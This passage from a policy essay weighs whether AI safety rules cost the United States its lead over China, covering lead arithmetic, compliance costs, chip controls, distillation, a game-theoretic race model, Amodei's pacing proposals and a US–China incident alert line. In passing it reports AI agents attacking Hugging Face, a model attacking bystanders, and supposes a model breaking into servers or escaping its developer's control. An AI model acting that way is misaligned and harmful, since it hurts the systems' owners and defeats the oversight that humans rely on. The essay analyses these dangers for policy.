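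A rule that slows development itself is more dangerous. Suppose it cuts the leader's progress by a share x, while the follower continues at the pace both had before. Each month, the leader then makes 1 − x months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower makes a full month's worth. The gap shrinks by x every month, so a lead of L months disappears after

L / x months

| Cut in the leader's progress | 4-month lead lasts | 8-month lead lasts |
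|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 months | 160 months |
| 10% | 40 months | 80 months |
| 20% | 20 months | 40 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 16 months |

Opponents are right to worry about the lower rows. A 20% cut would use up 2.4 months of the lead in its first year, more than twice what the 30-day review would use up in total. A 5% cut would use up 0.6 months a year, slowly enough for Congress to notice a mistake and repeal the rule.

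The formula assumes that the two countries were progressing equally fast, that the cut stays constant and that nothing else changes. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader's losses could compound and the lead could disappear sooner.

It also assumes that the follower doesn't depend on copying the leader, which is probably wrong here. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. They train on American models' answers, use methods that American companies have already proven, and buy specialised training data months later at a lower price. If the leader slows down, they have less to follow. Suppose Heron's rival needs four months with Heron to match it. By delaying Heron, the review also delays the rival's release, to July 31, and the lead stays at four months.

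A badly designed review could still turn a fixed delay into a lasting slowdown. The White House's testing framework of August 2026 would reportedly limit employees' access to a model during the review. Suppose each new model makes a company's researchers 20% faster, and they lose the use of it for 30 days out of every 75, the interval between OpenAI's two autumn releases. Their average progress would fall by

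(0.2 × 0.4) / 1.2 ≈ 6.7%

At that rate, a four-month lead would last 60 months. Officials could avoid most of this loss by letting staff keep using the model in a secure environment during the review.

### What would compliance cost?

Money spent on audits and reports can't be spent on chips, so compliance should slow a developer down a little. The delay can be roughly estimated from the lead that extra computing power provides. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead.

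Suppose Heron's developer spends $3 billion a year on AI and hires 50 people at $400,000 each to handle compliance. This costs $20 million, or about 0.7% of its budget. If all of it came out of computing power, the developer would fall behind by

3.25 × log₂(1 / 0.993) ≈ 0.03 months

or about a day. The same team would be a heavier burden for a company that had just reached the second tier of the FRONTIER Act, which starts at $1 billion of spending over three years. It would take 6% of that company's budget and cost it about nine days.

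The team and its salaries are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%. An outside check could add as much as €7,500. The Commission was forecasting the costs of its own proposal, and its figures were for products such as recruitment software, not frontier models. But if compliance also took 4% of Heron's budget, its developer would lose about six days.

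The calculation leaves out the time of the few people at each company who know how to run a frontier training project, which money can't easily replace. If auditors needed two weeks of their time every quarter, the developer would lose far more than a day. A law can limit this loss by letting one report serve several authorities.

### Would state laws and foreign rivals draw the money away?

Conflicting state laws could delay a launch more than any one of them would alone. None of the three frontier laws currently requires a test before launch, so their direct effect on release dates should be small. But if three states each required their own 30-day test, and the developer could run them at the same time, Heron would launch a month late. If each state insisted on testing the final version only after the previous state had finished, the delay would be 90 days and the four-month lead would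 shrink to one month. A single test accepted by all three states would avoid most of that delay. This is a good argument for coordinating state rules or replacing them with a federal rule, but not for having no rules.

Europe offers the best-known warning about investment. After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's Play store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. In 2022 the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues attributed both changes to the law. European executives fear a similar result from the AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the act's main duties for two years.

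The GDPR's effect on apps is serious evidence against broad rules. It is weaker evidence against frontier laws, because the GDPR applied to almost any app that handled personal data, including many made by one or two people. A law that covers five to ten developers with huge budgets can't destroy small firms in the same way unless it also imposes duties on the companies that build on those developers' models.

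It is too early to judge the AI Act's effect on European frontier developers, because the Commission could not enforce their duties until August 2026. Europe already had few developers at the frontier, so the Act can't be the main cause of its weak position. A developer also can't escape the Act by moving from Paris to San Francisco if it still sells its model in Europe. The more realistic risk is that developers launch in Europe late, or leave out some features, and European customers fall behind.

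An American developer would have even less reason to move. The chips, the investors and most of the best researchers are in the United States. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI.

### Does voluntary review turn into licensing?

The events of 2026 support this fear more than any other, because the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5 ten days after an executive order disclaimed licensing.

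The delays were short, 13 days for GPT-5.6 and 18 for Fable 5. A licence without a deadline could do much more harm. If officials took six months to license Heron, an equally good Chinese model would go on sale two months before it.

But the government needed no new safety law for any of this, so blocking such laws doesn't prevent licensing. A statute could limit licensing with a deadline like the one in the American AI Security Act. Opponents can fairly answer that agencies often extend deadlines by asking for more information. The statute would need a provision that such requests don't reset the deadline.

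### Chips, copying and theft

Several other factors are likely to affect the gap more than a reporting law would, and the largest is computing power. China can't buy the machines that make the most advanced chips and can't produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, largely because of export controls.

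These controls have had large gaps. Chinese companies have bought chips that fall just under the limits, including more than a million graphics cards this year, and smugglers have brought in others. But the companies have mostly rented chips abroad, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data to the rented servers over the internet could have taken months.

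A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close that route. It covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already doing this need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

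Early signs suggest that the rule matters. The Business Times, citing a person familiar with Moonshot, reported that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. A company's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. Even if each Kimi model were as close to the frontier at launch as before, Moonshot would on average be three months further behind. The 30-day review would shift the gap by about a third as much in the other direction. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap between Chinese models and their competitors could widen to as much as nine months.

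The effect will vary by company. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese hardware. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether that hardware can handle long training runs.

Distillation, by contrast, narrows the American lead. On computing power alone, Chinese developers should be about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving them four times as many chips. On September 8 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of distilling American models in an "aggressive, malicious and targeted" way. Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot in particular, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weaker hacking results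 as support for the charge. K3 may be weaker at hacking because American services refuse many hacking requests, which leaves less to copy. Moonshot has said that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

American developers have begun to hide their models' full reasoning and to block suspicious customers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But when a model writes code on a customer's machine, the customer can still see each step and train another model on those steps. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation should slow minor updates first, while limits on rented chips should mainly delay new flagship models.

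A country could lose its lead overnight if a model's weights were stolen. If a spy copied Heron's weights on March 1, the day its developer finished the model, China would have it that same day, however long the review took.

These comparisons make some opponents of regulation look inconsistent. Sacks said every month counts, but as AI czar he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, and Huang wants to sell China more chips. They argue that Chinese developers who use American chips stay dependent on American technology, which may be true in the long run. But at the conversion rate above, a sale that doubled Chinese developers' computing power would shorten the US lead by more than three months, and few of the rules discussed here would shorten it by as much.

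### Would any lead feel large enough?

In a December 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Qian argues that a bigger lead wouldn't settle the dispute. Several people in Washington told her that the United States needed stricter export controls so that it could get further ahead and then feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Judging by their policies, she thinks they believe a bigger lead is always better.

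Benchmarks have shown China behind for the whole of the past year, yet people kept saying that it was catching up. Qian thinks this is because they add other supposed advantages to the comparison, and she takes on several:

- **Talent.** A few famous researchers have returned to China, but leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.
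- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power is of little use without advanced chips.
- **Data.** Chinese and American developers start from largely the same internet text. Much of the recent progress comes from later training on specialised data, and China's industry for producing such data is young.

People also point to China's strength in using AI and in spreading open-weight models. Qian objects that opponents of regulation can switch from one advantage to another whenever a measurement goes against them. She calls the problem "less of a capability problem than a psychological one" and fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any slowdown.

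Her opponents can reasonably answer that estimates of the lead range from two months to eight, and that losing it might be much worse than keeping an unnecessary margin, so it isn't irrational to want more than the minimum. China's disadvantages could also shrink. If Huawei's chips prove good enough for long training runs in 2027, today's measurements will be a poor guide to 2028.

This answer justifies a safety margin, but a margin has a size. Suppose Congress wants a 30-day review, allows two months for errors in measuring the lead, and insists that the public lead never fall below one month. It then needs a measured lead of

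1 + 2 + 1 = 4 months

Epoch's figure for general ability would just meet that condition. CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek would meet it easily, and Raschka's 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro would fail it. A more cautious legislator could double the allowance for errors and require a six-month lead. Congress could write such a threshold into law, so that the review would lapse if the measured lead fell below it. Qian's criticism applies to people who would reject every threshold, because no measurement of China's progress could change their minds.

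## Can domestic rules help if rivals do not adopt them?

American law cannot make Chinese laboratories careful, but supporters of domestic rules argue that a country still gains by adopting them alone, because many of the dangers come from its own companies. American models carried out the best-known break-ins of 2026. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls such incidents a "warning shot".

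### What a country gains on its own

The best-supported benefit of monitoring is that it tells a government what its own companies have. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that when Anthropic built Mythos, no American regulator could demand to see it or block its release. The company chose a cautious release, but another company might not have. Government tests have since given officials facts they would otherwise have lacked, such as the British finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked bystanders more often than its predecessor. If a government learns in January what Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, can do, it has until the March launch to repair its own systems, whatever China does.

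The case for security duties rests partly on conjecture. Just Security cites reports that unauthorised users got into Mythos and other Anthropic models, so access controls can fail even at a company that takes safety seriously. But using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights, and nobody has shown that legal duties prevent either.

They would not have to prevent much theft to be worthwhile. Suppose Heron is four months ahead of its Chinese rival, and a spy who copied its weights on the first day would wipe out that lead. If a security duty cut the chance of such a theft from 20% to 10%, it would save on average

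0.1 × 4 months = 0.4 months

or about 12 days of lead. The compliance team in the last section's example cost Heron's developer about one day. A cut of a single percentage point in the chance of theft would make up for that.

Supporters also say that a serious accident could set an industry back further than a review would. This is mostly conjecture, because AI has not yet had an accident on that scale. The nearest evidence is that OpenAI stopped part of its frontier training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt. An attack that killed hospital patients would probably stop more work for longer.

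Even so, the argument holds only if the review catches the fault. If a review shortens the country's lead by a month and an accident would shorten it by a year, the review protects the lead only if it lowers the chance of an accident by at least 8 percentage points. Testers who missed the jailbreak in Fable 5 may struggle to achieve that. The harm to victims is a better reason to prevent an accident than the loss of the lead.

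The claim that tested products will win foreign buyers has the least support. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says rivals take more interest in a safety practice once job candidates tell them it is why they chose Anthropic, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He is describing his own company's strategy and gives no sales figures. Airbnb, by contrast, built on open-weight models because they gave it more flexibility. A foreign hospital might care more about safety tests than a travel company does, but nobody seems to have measured this.

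Domestic rules can also stop a country's own companies from racing each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI developers increasingly expect to need a slowdown, but that none can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A law that made every American developer wait 30 days would solve this problem within the United States, because none would lose ground to another, but the same problem would remain between countries.

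### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety rivals would give up to finish first. The three were then concerned with a race to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. Their model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
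- µ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 in a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

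Take two countries that know each other's capabilities. America has 0.9, China has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. When the leader is ahead by Δ, the most safety it can afford is

*s* = Δ / *e* = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

America's score is then 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. China could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but winning that way would be worth just under 0.3 points to it. Letting America win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points to China, so it has no reason to do this. America wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

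If America chose a safety level of 0.7 instead, its score would fall to 0.2. China could then win with a safety level of almost 0.4, while an American victory would be worth only 0.35 to it, so China would race and America would lose. In this model, a lead therefore lets a country choose a higher safety level and still win, but hostility lowers the level it can choose. With enmity at 1, the same lead would allow a safety level of only 0.3.

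The countries might know less than this. If neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. Cutting safety slightly, by ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, and the extra risk costs ε/*n*. The two balance when

*s* = µ / (*en*)

With µ = 1 and an enmity of 1 between two teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, averaged over all possible capabilities and calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

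| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More enmity raises the danger in every row of the table. Knowing more about capabilities also raises it, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to skimp on safety. Adding teams usually makes things worse. With no knowledge of capabilities and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, more teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

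The result about the number of teams gives some support to domestic rules. If a law made four American companies adopt the same level of safety, their race with one Chinese company would be closer to a race between two teams than one among five. The percentages are of little use for real policy, since nobody can measure enmity or safety on these scales.

### Where states differ from the teams

The race model assumes that the race ends when one team wins. But in 2026 the leading AI companies overtake each other every few months, and a country that is behind in March can still sell a good model in July. The race model also counts only the winner's safety. A careful leader is not enough to make the world safe, because the loser's AI can cause a disaster too, for example if criminals misuse an open-weight model that is six months behind.

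The model also fixes each team's capability before the race starts, whereas states can reduce a rival's capability with export controls or raise their own by stealing weights. Unlike the teams, states deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward restraint or punish cheating. Governments also mostly set rules for the companies that build AI models rather than building them themselves. Those companies may hide things from them, so a government can sincerely promise safety and still fail to deliver it.

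The political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors have since modelled the trade-off between safety and performance, including the possibility that developers respond to progress in safety by taking more risk. Suppose a new technique halves the yearly chance that Heron escapes its developer's control, from 2% to 1%. If the developer then gives Heron access to twice as many computer systems, and the danger grows in proportion, the chance returns to 2%. A legal minimum for safety would preserve some of the gain that developers would otherwise give up to compete.

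A race to superintelligence may also defeat its own purpose. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone assumes that Americans would still control an AI that powerful. If superintelligence let one country dominate the others, a rival that saw it coming would have a strong motive for sabotage or war. If it gave only a modest advantage, countries would have less reason to take large risks to get it a few months early.

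This is a good argument against racing as a plan, but it doesn't show that a country should stop alone. The fear that the winner will dominate the loser makes a race dangerous, and it is also a reason not to let a rival win. Bauschard himself thinks the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories believe companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say each company and country faces intense competitive pressure.

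The letter asks Washington to back international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories want this effort to build on existing work to monitor model releases, according to the text thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter does not call for a slowdown now, so someone who opposes any slowdown today could consistently sign it.

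In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had become convinced companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

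He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
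- **Global coordination.** Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Embedded evaluators would cover much of what state reporting laws miss about internal models, since they could see Heron while only staff were using it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

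*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, suggests how the second step could work. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, other developers would pause too, and all would wait for an investigation. The paper lists antitrust law among the main obstacles, which is why Amodei wants government support.

Amodei thinks pacing could give researchers "an extra year or two" to work on making AI safe. But he also says that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and by most measurements that lead is between two and eight months, which is less than a year even at the high end. The new limits on rented chips might add about three months, if the forecasts for Moonshot are right, for a lead of at most 11 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tight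 controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and more protection against theft and distillation. By his own reasoning, democracies would need these measures to slow down for even one year, and they would almost certainly need China's cooperation as well to slow down for two.

The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that the United States might be able to slow down alone because it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. Chinese developers might slow down too if they had less American progress to follow, but relying on this for a whole year would be dangerous. Chinese companies would have a strong incentive to learn to lead, and by the time the US government noticed that they had, the United States might have lost much of its lead.

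In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The first three would mostly produce information, so Congress could adopt them without deciding how much of the lead to give up.

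### Too slow, or not slow enough?

Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with him. Anthropic itself has published one of the stronger statements of this fear, a 2028 scenario in which authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use the best models to automate repression.

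Fear of that outcome is a strong argument against a large slowdown by one side, but a much weaker one against reporting or testing, which need not slow development. People often use it against both. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. Bauschard adds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in models would not obviously lead to military domination, because factories, energy and alliances matter too.

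Others distrust the plan because of who proposed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race encourages recklessness, but he notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. He doesn't think the industry should police itself. His objection supports having governments choose the evaluators and set the limits, which would still allow pacing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to hold back China through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. Since Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China, Beijing has some reason to doubt that his third step is an offer between equals.

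People who want a halt think pacing is far too little. More than 50,000 people have signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* explains that the campaign group PauseAI mainly wants an international pause, enforced by a treaty that China would sign. The objection about China therefore applies to proposals to stop American developers first, but not to PauseAI's main proposal.

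Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement is largely about whether careful developers can make AI safe. Pacing makes sense if another year of research would solve most of the problem, but a year's delay mainly postpones the danger if nobody knows how to control a much smarter system. Amodei's belief is the judgement of an expert with a commercial stake, and no experiment has tested it.

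A halt would also be harder to verify than a slowdown, because a secret project would gain much more from cheating if everyone else had stopped than if they were still moving at a moderate speed.

### An alert line between Washington and Beijing

Trump's opposition to slowing down has not prevented talks with China. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

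At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue, which the White House calls the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", while Xi stressed human control. China confirmed the dialogue and the channel on September 26, but its foreign ministry neither adopted nor rejected the name, saying only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

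In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he had earlier mentioned agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible agenda items.

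The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. Chinese ministries objected to the rule. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails", but a single report is weak evidence of such a commitment.

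The dialogue continued despite the dispute over chips, so the two governments can evidently cooperate on accidents while competing over hardware, at least for a few weeks. But neither has accepted any limit on what its companies may build. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

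The alert line also lacks basic details. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Consultant Paul Triolo expects one to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

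Triolo's trigger would have covered several incidents in 2026 if the computers had been in the other country, while Chan's might have covered none. A low threshold would give both sides practice using the line, but each government would also regularly learn about the other's security failures.

### Can either side check the other?

A government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for alerting each other.

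Heron's break-in on January 11 shows why. Suppose the server it broke into was in Shanghai. If Heron deceived nobody, its developer probably wouldn't have to tell any American authority. A Beijing company whose model broke into a server in Chicago might not have to tell the Chinese government either. In both cases the alert line could go unused until the victim noticed the break-in, and the victim's government might mistake an accident for an attack. Domestic reporting duties are therefore close to a precondition for an alert system. Without them, the victim's government could still use the line to ask questions, and companies could volunteer information, but the other side can't rely on either.

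An agreement to limit training would need different information. Suppose both countries promised that no company would train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 100,000 of them would need

10²⁷ / (10⁵ × 4.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 230 days

Inspectors who visited every three months could find such a run before it ended. A state might also spot a very large data centre without the other side's help, through satellite images or records of chip sales. But the size of the building doesn't show whether its chips are training one forbidden model or serving millions of customers. To find out, inspectors need the operator's records and need to know that no other site is sharing the work.

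Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent. States that accept full safeguards must keep records of their nuclear material, and international inspectors check those records. Neither Washington nor Beijing yet requires a complete domestic register of large AI training runs that inspectors could check. The closest equivalents are American state laws that identify large developers, the EU's notices for models that will be sold in Europe, and China's new registrations for exports.

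Promises about conduct, such as testing a model before staff use it, would be even harder to verify. Almost all the evidence is inside the company, so an agreement would need something like Amodei's embedded evaluators. Domestic monitoring would be necessary but not sufficient, because the Chinese government has little reason to believe an evaluator chosen by the US government. Each side would have to admit foreign or neutral inspectors, or find technical ways to prove what a data centre had been used for without exposing the model.

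In the race model, teams can become less careful when they know each other's capabilities, which is another reason to limit what inspectors pass on. An inspector could confirm that Heron's training stayed below the agreed limit without revealing how well Heron hacks. That would also protect the developer's secrets. Any American company would want that protection before letting a Chinese inspector access its servers.

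A government also has to be able to keep its promise. If the United States agreed to a six-month pause in training and one developer refused, no federal statute written for AI would let an official stop the run. Export laws cover transfers to foreigners and would be poorly suited to stopping American engineers working at home. Both governments could learn through monitoring that the company had broken the pause, but Washington would need a power like the one in the FRONTIER Act to stop the training.
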